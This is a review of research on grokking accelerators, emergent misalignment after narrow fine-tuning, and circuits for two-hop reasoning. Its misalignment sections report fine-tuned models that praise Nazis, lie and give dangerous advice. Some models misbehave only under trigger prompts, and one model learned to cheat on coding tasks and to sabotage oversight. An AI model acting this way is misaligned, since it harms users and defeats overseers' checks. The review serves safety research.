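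A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps without first memorizing. Prieto and colleagues also compared the method with a sweep of weight decay strengths, which most papers on accelerators omit. More weight decay shortened the delay until, at a strength of 8, the network no longer generalized fully. The orthogonal-gradient method, which has no strength to tune, was faster than the best value in the sweep. The method gets an A for this task because it follows from their explanation of the delay and beat a tuned baseline. The credit goes to the training-dynamics account, since the method requires no knowledge of how the network does the arithmetic.

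They also removed the delay in a much simpler way, by representing each number as a random code of 14 binary digits instead of a separate symbol. This made the training set harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together.

### Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, approached the delay as a problem in signal processing. A network memorizes quickly and generalizes slowly, so they guessed that the slowly changing part of the gradient drives generalization. Their method adds a multiple of the recent average gradient to the current one:

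new gradient = current gradient + λ × average of the last 100 gradients

With λ = 5, a steady gradient of 0.1 becomes 0.6, while a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 hardly changes because its average is close to zero. A later version uses a running average, which needs much less memory.

On multiplication modulo 97, an unmodified network needed 39,890 steps to reach 95% accuracy on held-out examples. The filter reduced this to 2,940 steps, a 13.6-fold speedup, and switching it on only after memorization increased the speedup to 20.8-fold. The widely quoted speedup of more than 50-fold comes from combining the filter with weight decay and comparing the result with an unmodified run that apparently had no weight decay. Weight decay alone does not explain the gain, because the same amount without the filter made training unstable in this setup. But Lee and colleagues chose λ and the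 length of the average from 28 combinations tried on this task, and nothing suggests that they tuned the unmodified run as carefully. Each step also took 2.4 times as long with the filter, so the 50-fold speedup in steps was about 20-fold in actual time.

Lee and colleagues designed Grokfast without a circuit account. They based it on the idea that slowly varying components of the gradient produce generalization, which does not describe what the network computes.

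### Three accelerators compared

In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) compared Grokfast and the orthogonal-gradient method with their own accelerator, GrokAlign. GrokAlign adds a little random noise to each training input and penalizes the network if its output changes much. They derived it from a theory of how trained networks respond to small changes in their inputs. They also adopted a common explanation of the delay, that a network behaves almost like a linear model at first and only later learns useful features. They expected the penalty to make the network learn those features sooner.

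The table gives the average number of passes through the training set before generalization, over ten random seeds. Where some runs failed, it also gives the number that succeeded.

| Task | Unmodified | Grokfast | Orthogonal gradient | GrokAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (whether two bits differ) | 148 | 148 | 59 (2 of 10) | 97 |
| Sparse parity | 2,000 | 1,629 (9 of 10) | 242 | 101 |
| Digits, cross-entropy loss | 2,070 | 2,230 | 2,570 | 329 |
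| Digits, squared-error loss | 7,630 | 7,300 (1 of 10) | None succeeded | 1,170 |
| Modular addition | 265 | 251 | None succeeded | 166 |

Grokfast gave no statistically significant speedup on any of the five tasks. The orthogonal-gradient method worked very well on parity but failed completely on modular addition, the kind of task on which Prieto and colleagues had reported its best results. GrokAlign helped on all five. However, Walker and colleagues, who developed GrokAlign, ran the comparison, and rival methods often do worse when their inventors don't tune them. The comparison also omits stronger weight decay. GrokAlign's success is therefore good but not conclusive evidence for the training-dynamics account behind it.

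### Rewarding the right structure

None of these methods uses information about addition, but *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tests some that do. A one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the table. Howe sorted the training examples into groups and added a reward that increased when the network gave similar internal vectors to examples in the same group and different vectors to the rest. Only the grouping varied between runs. The true grouping put together examples with the same a + b, a related but wrong one used a − b, and a control used random groups of the same sizes.

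The trigonometric algorithm makes a − b an interesting choice because the network can compute cos(w(a−b)) as cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb), which uses the same terms as a + b with one sign reversed. Rewarding a − b should therefore encourage the network to place numbers on circles, even though it is the wrong answer. A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added a grouping that is just as orderly but doesn't suit circles. It put together examples whose two numbers fall in the same blocks of ten, such as 23 + 41 and 27 + 48. Another new grouping paired each example only with its mirror image, such as 23 + 41 with 41 + 23.

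| Examples rewarded for similarity | Runs that generalized within 50,000 passes |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| Same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Mirror images | 15 of 15 |
| Same blocks of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| None, with the weight norm copied from a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

The contrast between a − b and blocks of ten is the best evidence here for the circuit. Both groupings put together examples with different answers, so a theory in which wrong groupings always do harm would predict failure for both. The trigonometric algorithm predicts different outcomes for the two. Howe states this prediction in the first paper, which also reports the result but still lists the experiment among those yet to be run, so the prediction seems to have come first. It gets a B, credited to the full circuit description, because nobody tested whether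 a simpler method could have predicted which groupings would fail. Several of the blocks-of-ten runs had substantial test accuracy when training ended, so grokking may have been greatly delayed in them rather than permanently blocked.

The last row of the table tests whether a higher weight norm could explain why the rewarded networks generalized. The extra reward raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, so Howe trained ordinary networks while forcing their norms to follow those recorded in the a + b runs. None generalized, so the higher norm cannot be the explanation. The delay law predicts these failures, since norms that high should postpone grokking far beyond 50,000 passes. The law does not hold for the rewarded networks, which generalized despite their high norms.

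### Structure or a smaller norm?

The true grouping did not work well as an accelerator. At full strength, its median speedup was 1.25, but each pass took about 1.5 times as long to compute, so a typical run took longer overall. At lower strengths, it slowed the typical run. It also made training less reliable, since every ordinary run generalized but 8 of the 30 rewarded runs did not.

Howe suspected that the inflated norm caused the failures and predicted that holding it down would prevent them while keeping the benefit. With the reward in place and the norm held at 45, all ten runs generalized, with a median speedup of 8.6 and a maximum of 22. Howe's follow-up attributes the speedup largely to the norm rather than to structure, because holding the norm near 45 without any reward sped up generalization just as much.

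The reward did make the choice of norm matter much less. Setting the norm ten units too high slowed ordinary training at least 31-fold, but rewarded training only 1.22-fold. This is useful because nobody knows the best norm for a new task in advance. The 31-fold figure is also an unplanned check on the delay law. If the usual norm is 45, ten units raise ρ by 0.22, and the exponent of 15.45 for networks with attention gives a 31-fold slowdown. The match is partly luck, since 45 is approximate and 31 is a lower bound, but it holds across networks that the two groups trained on different moduli.

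Mirror images gave the best results, with a median speedup of 2.7 on their own and 17 with the norm held at 45. They require no answers, only the knowledge that a + b equals b + a. However, the obvious baseline is missing, which is to use that same knowledge to add the mirrored examples to the training set. This would raise the training set's share of the table from 30% to about 51%, and Power and colleagues had already found that more data shortens the delay.

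The timing of the reward mattered too. Rewarding the true grouping for only the first 2,000 passes gave a speedup of 2.7 with no failures. Leaving the reward on gave 1.25 with two failures in ten, and applying it for 2,000 passes starting at pass 2,000 gave 2.1. A little early structure apparently helps the rest of training, while a longer reward keeps inflating the norm. This supports Howe's view that the delay is the time a network takes to form suitable features.

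### Why the speedups disagree

Howe also ran Grokfast on the same task and got a median speedup of about 1.3, compared with more than 50 in the original paper. Howe's unmodified runs already had strong weight decay, which leaves much less for a filter to improve. Howe used standard filter settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had chosen theirs for the task. Both differences lower the speedup, but the two papers don't show how much each contributed.

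The room for improvement also varies widely. Unmodified networks took a median of 19,950 passes to learn modular addition in Howe's experiments and 265 in those of Walker and colleagues. A 50-fold speedup of the second would mean generalizing in about five passes. In Howe's follow-up, adding layer normalization cut the median for otherwise unmodified networks from about 20,000 passes to 6,250. This threefold speedup came from a component that most engineers would have included from the start, and it is larger than several of the speedups from purpose-built methods.

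Combining methods does not multiply their speedups. When Howe added Grokfast at its standard strength to the true grouping, all ten runs failed. At a tenth of that strength, five of ten runs succeeded, with no gain over the other ways of controlling the norm.

### Boosting and suppressing curvature

Xu also tested whether the curvature that the commutator defect measures helps cause grokking. Two interventions increased this curvature. One pushed the weights once in the direction where the order of steps matters, and the other repeatedly added noise at right angles to the gradient. Two more interventions confined training mostly to the few directions along which an earlier run had moved. One deleted the part of each gradient outside those directions, and the other only penalized it.

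On the bracket task, an unmodified network grokked at about step 2,900. The kick brought this forward to step 1,500, the noise sped it up by about 40%, and deleting part of the gradient delayed it to step 4,500. On SCAN, the noise seemed to help, but the kick prevented grokking within the training budget. Deletion delayed grokking to step 28,500, and the penalty prevented it. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, boosting had no effect and both kinds of suppression prevented grokking.

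The claim of faster grokking on SCAN is weak. Xu reports a 32% improvement over the fastest unmodified run, but that run took about 9,500 steps and the noisy run about 8,500, only 11% fewer. Other ordinary SCAN runs in the same paper, at the same learning rate, grokked between steps 6,500 and 7,200, sooner than the noisy run. The result for the kick on the bracket task is more convincing, since grokking came sooner with the kick than in any of the three unmodified seeds at that learning rate.

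Suppression slowed or stopped grokking on all three tasks, and Xu concludes that this curvature is necessary. But confining a network to a few directions removes much of its freedom to learn anything. Xu ran no control that removed an equally large random part of the gradient, so the results get a B at most.

### What carries over to ordinary training

Most engineers never see a long delay between memorizing and generalizing. *Omnigrok* offers a good explanation: starting weights are ordinarily about the right size and datasets are ordinarily large. Some small tasks have no delay either. When Howe trained networks on artificial grammars, they generalized at once and then got worse, falling from a median peak accuracy of 90% to 73% at the end of training. Rewarding the right structure raised these figures to 95% and 76% but did not stop the decline.

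StableMax and the orthogonal gradient have had the most realistic tests of the methods described here. Prieto and colleagues tried them on an 18-layer image classifier and on GPT-2 small, an early language model with about 124 million weights. The table shows test accuracy. For text, an answer counts as correct if the right token is among the model's top five predictions.

| Data | Ordinary training | StableMax | Orthogonal gradient |
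|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 60.0% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 69.3% | 65.9% | 69.0% |
| Wikipedia text | 60.5% | 51.9% | 59.6% |

The orthogonal gradient improved one result by 2.7 percentage points and otherwise made little difference. StableMax made the language model much worse. StableMax is meant to keep a network learning after it has fitted every training example. The language model was trained on its text only once, so it is unlikely to have reached that point. In that case, the slower growth of s(x) mainly makes it harder for the model to assign high probabilities when it should.

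Rounding errors are a practical concern in larger models, which often use low-precision numbers to save time and memory. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2023 study by D'Angelo and colleagues, who found that weight decay helps avoid such errors in mixed-precision training of language models.

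## Limiting what language models generalize from fine-tuning

The methods for speeding up grokking try to make models generalize sooner. Developers who adapt a language model to a special task can have the opposite problem, because the model may learn more from the examples than they intended. They usually adapt it by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialized dataset. "Generalization" is used more loosely here, to mean that a general tendency in the model's answers carries over to new questions, and that tendency may be a bad one.

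### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. Nothing in the examples drew attention to the flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*.

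In the standard test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports misalignment rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

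Betley and colleagues also tried two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The teaching dataset has the same answers as the harmful one, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. The model apparently learns something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

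### A persona inside the model

At every layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into a few directions, or *features*, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, which they narrowed down in four steps.

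1. They ran the model on the same 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and subtracted it in the misaligned models to see whether they recovered.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features most strongly.

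The strongest of the ten remaining features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main set of fine-tuned models. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens one of these characters because doing so makes the bad answers more probable. On this account, the model also picks up the character's other habits.

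This account of representations identifies an internal quantity and shows that changing it changes behavior. It isn't a full circuit description because it doesn't explain how the model computes that quantity or turns it into an answer. Another proposal explains why training produces general misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned only on the narrow task. This closely resembles the argument from circuit efficiency.

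The finding has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the search on four open-weight models, and steering with the features it found cut misalignment to as little as about 1%. But describing the cause as a single persona oversimplifies it. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction from each of four harmful datasets and corrected for what all activations have in common. The directions for insecure code and bad medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs had similarities of 0.12 or less. Repeating the code experiment with new random seeds gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise doesn't explain the differences between datasets.

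The training method also affects generalization. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. When a 32-billion-weight model was fine-tuned on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned with LoRA, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small add-on lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so strengthening an existing persona is the easiest way to lower the loss.

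### Predicting the shift from the training data

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a simpler way to find a direction in 2025, the *persona vector*, which requires no autoencoder. To get a vector for "evil", a researcher asks the model the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions), one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. A second model discards the answers that don't fit their prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations at one layer:

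persona vector = average over evil answers − average over helpful answers

The same vector can be used to score training data before any fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for one example:

score = v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

where v is the persona vector. Suppose there are only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the training answer gives (3, 4) and the model's own answer gives (2, 1), their projections on v are 5 and 2, so the score is 3. A high average score for a dataset means that its answers lie further toward "evil" than what the model would have written by itself, so fine-tuning should move the model that way. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports, the persona-vector paper found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly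 the model then showed the trait. That shift is only known after training. The projection is the part that makes a forecast possible.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on four datasets in which half the answers were bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every case. Training on only the worst 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

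The projections worked well when the bad answers resembled the tested behavior, as with bad medical advice, and poorly when they did not. On math problems containing mistakes, a faster version that skips the model's own answer sometimes failed entirely. This weakness matters because people most need a forecast when the data look unrelated to the behavior that follows. *Influence functions*, which use gradients to estimate how each example changed a trained model, were more reliable on such data but took about 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projections. Kowal and colleagues got the best results by combining influence functions with the persona vector, but that method requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to forecast before training.

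Without a mechanistic account, an engineer would probably have a language model read the dataset to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Alignment Forecasting*, using 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behavior. The task was to predict whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a given behavior. Leading language models did little better than chance when simply asked. In a better system, a model inspected the dataset and rated how coherently and how broadly it encouraged bad behavior, and a small statistical model combined these ratings with base rates. The system was tested on new datasets and on stronger models than any it was fitted to. In 80% of comparisons between a case where the behavior appeared and one where it did not, it gave the higher probability to the case where it appeared.

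Nobody seems to have compared this system with persona vectors on the same datasets. Unlike this system, projections onto persona vectors require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Chen and colleagues included the breadth rating because earlier work had traced emergent misalignment to a broad persona, and the system's final forecasts rely almost entirely on that rating.

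Drake and Eberstadt tried another predictor. They measured how steeply the training loss changes when activations move along the persona direction, and compared this with misalignment after full fine-tuning. The second column gives a separate rating of how openly harmful the training answers were.

| Training data | Openly harmful (rating) | Loss slope along persona | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
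| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The slope puts all four datasets in the right order, unlike the harm rating. However, four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt measured these slopes on models that had already finished training. The slope result gets a C because it explains the ordering after the fact. The projection of training data gets a B. It made a prediction in advance that retraining confirmed, but it has not predicted better than a language model that reads the data.

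### Steering toward the trait during training

The persona-vector paper also proposed *preventative steering*, which adds the unwanted vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning:

steered activations = activations + α × persona vector

The developer pushes the model toward evil during training to keep it from becoming evil, and stops adding the vector when training ends. Suppose the training data favor activations 3 units further along the vector. If steering supplies the 3 units, the weights don't need to change, and the model is back where it started once the steering stops. If steering instead subtracts 3 units, the weights have to supply 6, and all 6 remain afterwards.

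Drake and Eberstadt tested the second case on a 7-billion-parameter model learning bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, averaged over three seeds. Steering with random vectors of the same length gave 15 to 19%. Most people would expect steering away from the persona to lower the share, so this result is some of the best evidence that steering works because the weights compensate for it.

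Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with several remedies that don't use the model's internals. One penalizes the model when its output probabilities drift from those of the original model. Another mixes in ordinary question-and-answer data (5% extra in this study). A refined version selects ordinary answers to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. *Inoculation prompting* puts an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" before every training example and removes it after training. The instruction accounts for the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to become bad in general.

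They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The table shows averages over the four. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. "Narrow" is the percentage of misaligned answers on the subject of the training data, a proxy for how well the model still learns what the dataset teaches.

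| Method | Broad, 7B | Narrow, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Drift penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Mixing in random data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Mixing in selected data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

Steering suppressed broad misalignment best, by a wide margin in the larger model. But it also blocked much of the narrow learning, while mixing in selected data blocked almost none. This is a concern because steering might also interfere with harmless tasks, even though failing to learn bad medical advice is not itself a problem.

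Kaczér and colleagues also tested steering on two harmless tasks. When they taught the 7B model algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, steering did not impair learning, but the drift penalty kept the model from learning the swapped meanings at all. On questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer, the model answered 49% correctly with steering and 42% with ordinary fine-tuning. Computing the steering vector took less than an hour on one GPU.

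The results were different for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and learns from their scores. With ordinary training, a 3-billion-weight model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics. With weak steering it stayed at 66%, and with the strength used for fine-tuning it fell to 38%. Inoculation prompting and mixing in data did no harm. Steering probably did harm because the model has to learn from answers it generates while being steered with the evil vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also points out that the original study did not check whether steered models still refuse harmful requests.

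Preventative steering gets a B. The method follows directly from the mechanistic account, and an independent group confirmed that it works. But the comparison doesn't include steering with random vectors, each score comes from a single run, and a method based on data selection better balanced suppressing the trait with learning the task.

### Removing a concept during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions from a model's activations instead of adding them. The researchers first collect candidate directions from either a sparse autoencoder or *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They interpret the candidates and pick the ones that represent unwanted concepts. During every step of fine-tuning, they remove the part of the activations that points along those directions,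 just as the orthogonal-gradient method for grokking removes part of the gradient. Since the model can't use those concepts while it trains, it has to fit the data some other way. The researchers test the finished model without this removal.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They tried a simpler version on the general 32B model, projecting out one persona direction derived from the model's own misaligned answers, so they didn't have to interpret candidates. They also ran inoculation prompting on the same setup.

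| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 4.75% |
| Random direction removed | 4.4% |
| Persona direction removed | 1.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 0.0% |

The random control shows that the benefit depends on the choice of direction and doesn't come from disturbing the activations in general. It comes close to Woodward's ideal of changing one cause and little else. Inoculation still did better, but with only one training run per method, the gap between 1.6% and zero may not mean much. The rate of insecure code fell from 28% with ordinary training to about 8% with the persona direction removed and 10% in both the random control and the inoculated model, so all three changes seem to weaken the narrow skill as well.

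Drake and Eberstadt warn against treating removal as a general remedy, because steering away from the persona had doubled misalignment in the medical experiment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that subtracting a vector differs from projecting it out. With subtraction, the weights can compensate by moving further toward the persona, whereas projection sets that component to zero however large it has become. Projection lowered misalignment in both studies. The arithmetic is convincing, but Drake and Eberstadt's medical test applied projection only after training, where it cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so it doesn't show what projection would do during training on such data.

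Concept ablation also gets a B. It is specific to the account and has a proper control, but in the one direct comparison here, adding a single sentence to the training prompts worked better.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

The simpler remedies also have a serious weakness, because some prompts can still trigger misbehavior. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that inoculated models behaved well by default but misbehaved under the system prompt "You are evil", and to some extent even under "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined this systematically. The researchers mixed insecure code into ordinary chat data and asked the standard questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training examples.

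When 20% of the training mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time with the formatting instruction, and GPT-4.1 did so 31% of the time. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples worked better but still left a rate of 0.41% with the instruction. GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching dataset, which had looked safe in the original study, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions also mentioned a class.

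Inoculation could also create new triggers. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on harmful data identified as Adolf Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs. But using the same prompt at test time raised the rate to almost 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the identity back in a substantial share of answers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) refines the method by giving the inoculation prompt only to examples that may contain the bad behavior and pairing the clean ones with varied ordinary prompts. This reduced broad misalignment in all of its harmful-advice experiments.

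Wang and colleagues had found an internal sign of misalignment in similar circumstances a year earlier. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, but the standard test detected no misalignment until the share of bad answers reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also showed 0% misalignment on the standard test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

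Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on mixtures with as little as 5% insecure code misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data, which makes it less plausible that Wang and colleagues' 5% result was a false alarm. The two groups used different mixtures, so nobody has yet shown that the feature rises in exactly those models that have hidden triggers. A well-chosen prompt can also identify these models, but choosing it requires knowing what was unusual about the training data, whereas measuring the feature's activity does not.

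Wang and colleagues relied on already knowing about the misbehavior to find the feature, using misaligned answers both to rank the features and to test them. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million, but someone would still have to recognize them as a warning. The feature gets a B as an early-warning signal because Wang and colleagues set no alarm threshold in advance and did not compare it with prompts that resemble the training data.

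Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering or concept ablation for hidden triggers. The persona account gives some reason to expect fewer of them, because neither method adds a phrase to the training prompts that could later serve as a trigger. However, preventative steering is applied only during training, so an input that happens to activate the same direction at test time might bring the bad behavior back.

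## Predicting failure to combine known facts

A language model can know every fact that a question requires and still fail to combine them. "Barack's wife was born in?" is a *two-hop question*, because the model has to combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" with "Michelle was born in 1964". Michelle, the *bridge* between the two facts, doesn't appear in the question. Writing out the first step usually helps, but in the experiments below the model has to answer immediately.

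Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a circuit for such questions, used it to explain a complete failure, and derived a fix from the explanation.

### Facts seen only alone

Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts of the form (Barack, wife, Michelle), which makes 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 single facts and on many two-hop questions with answers, which they built from only 95% of the facts. The network saw the remaining 2,000 only as single facts.

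The in-distribution test uses new combinations of the 95% of facts, and the out-of-distribution test uses combinations of the other 5%. With 7.2 training combinations per single fact, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. In-distribution accuracy was at most 9.2% by then, but it became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps, so the network grokked. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger networks learned in fewer steps but also failed the out-of-distribution test.

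### Finding the circuit

Wang and colleagues used two tools to look inside. The *logit lens* applies the network's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the word that the network would produce if it stopped there. *Causal tracing* tests whether a particular activation matters:

1. Run the network on a question and record its activations.
2. Change one word of the question so that the answer changes, and record the activations again.
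3. Repeat the first run, but replace one activation with its counterpart from the second run.
4. Count how often this changes the answer.

On 300 training questions, these tools showed a circuit with two halves. By layer 5, the position of the word "wife" holds "Michelle", and the position of "born in" still holds "born in". Layers 5 to 8 then combine the two and look up "1964".

The first lookup was in place before grokking began. "Michelle" was already readable at layer 5, but changing it hardly affected the answer, so the network was probably answering whole questions from memory. During grokking, the link from "Michelle" to the answer became much stronger, apparently because the network was building the second lookup in its upper layers.

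That lookup needs its own copy of the facts, because a standard transformer uses different weights in every layer and its upper layers cannot retrieve a fact stored only in the lower ones. Storing "Michelle was born in 1964" again in the upper layers helps the model answer training questions that use it as a second hop, but not if the fact appears only alone. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the out-of-distribution questions also produced the right bridge and the right second relation at layer 5. The failure therefore occurs in the upper layers, and they inferred that the second copy is missing.

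The same explanation accounts for the networks' success in a second experiment, where they compared two entities, as in "Is Anna older than Ben?" Some facts again never appeared in training comparisons, but this time the network could use them correctly after it grokked. The lower layers look up both ages at the same time, and the upper layers compare them. Neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the network needs only one copy of each fact.

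Wang and colleagues observed both results before explaining them and call the success on comparisons surprising. The explanation gets a C, credited to the full circuit description. It is a fairly good C because one difference between two circuits explains the opposite results.

### The mix of data matters more than the amount

The circuit also suggests why grokking speeds up when training includes more combinations. A network that memorizes has to store all the single facts and all the training combinations, while one that uses the rule needs at most two copies of each single fact. There are 40,000 single facts, and 38,000 of them appear in combinations. At nine combinations per fact, memorizing therefore takes 40,000 + 9 × 38,000 = 382,000 stored facts, compared with at most 80,000 for the rule.

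| Combinations per single fact | Stored facts when memorizing | Stored facts with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | about 177,000 | at most 80,000 |
| 9 | about 382,000 | at most 80,000 |
| 18 | about 724,000 | at most 80,000 |

This is the circuit-efficiency argument, with the number of stored facts in place of weight norm. Doubling the number of entities doubles both columns and leaves their ratio unchanged, so it should not speed up grokking. In experiments with the ratio fixed at nine, test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy by about the same number of passes at every dataset size tested. Raising the ratio did speed up grokking. At a ratio of 18, in-distribution accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

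Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but the two findings are easy to reconcile. In modular addition, extra data increases only what the memorizing solution has to store, whereas a solution that combines facts by a rule also has to store any added facts. This count of stored facts gets a C for the two-circuit account, because it came after the training curves and nobody measured the weight norms of the two solutions.

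### Sharing layers

If the upper layers lack a copy of some facts, they could use the lower layers' weights instead. Based on this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4, so the input passes through the same four layers twice. Out-of-distribution accuracy then rose from zero, although much more slowly than in-distribution accuracy.

Sharing layers was not a new idea. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Universal Transformer of 2019 and describes a 2022 model by Csordás and colleagues that used shared layers, with other additions, to handle longer and deeper combinations. An engineer could therefore have tried sharing layers without knowing about the circuit, but the circuit gives a specific reason to expect sharing to work here.

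Kohli and colleagues ran the better test, using a dataset of the same size and mix and training networks that applied a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one pass through the block, out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero. With two passes, the network learned to combine the neglected facts after about 7,000 epochs, and with four, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as two passes through the block, never succeeded, which rules out extra computation as the cause. The two papers share an author, Huan Sun, so the replication is not fully independent.

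*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve circuits. In this account, a network learns to treat two inputs as interchangeable only after training on enough examples in which they lead to the same results. The amount of data needed grows as a power of the number of symbols, and it depends mainly on the task rather than on the network's size or design. This explains why networks fail to combine facts that never appeared in combinations during training, but not why sharing layers fixes the failure when the training data stay the same. Layer sharing gets a B, credited to the full circuit description. It doesn't get an A because neither study compared it with adding training combinations.

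Looped networks can also apply the rule more times than they did in training. A network trained by Kohli and colleagues learned chains of up to 16 facts and solved chains of up to 24 when allowed extra passes at test time. An earlier version had seemed to solve chains of 80, but when they swapped activations between questions, they found that mainly the last few relations affected the answer, because those relations nearly determined the final entity. They rebuilt the dataset to remove this shortcut, which test accuracy alone had not revealed.

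### Is a missing copy the whole problem?

The storage explanation also predicts that a neglected fact will work as a first hop, which uses the lower layers, but not as a second. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports this pattern. The researchers then removed some ordinary facts from only the second position in training questions. The network could no longer use them there, although they still appeared in other roles. This prediction gets a B.

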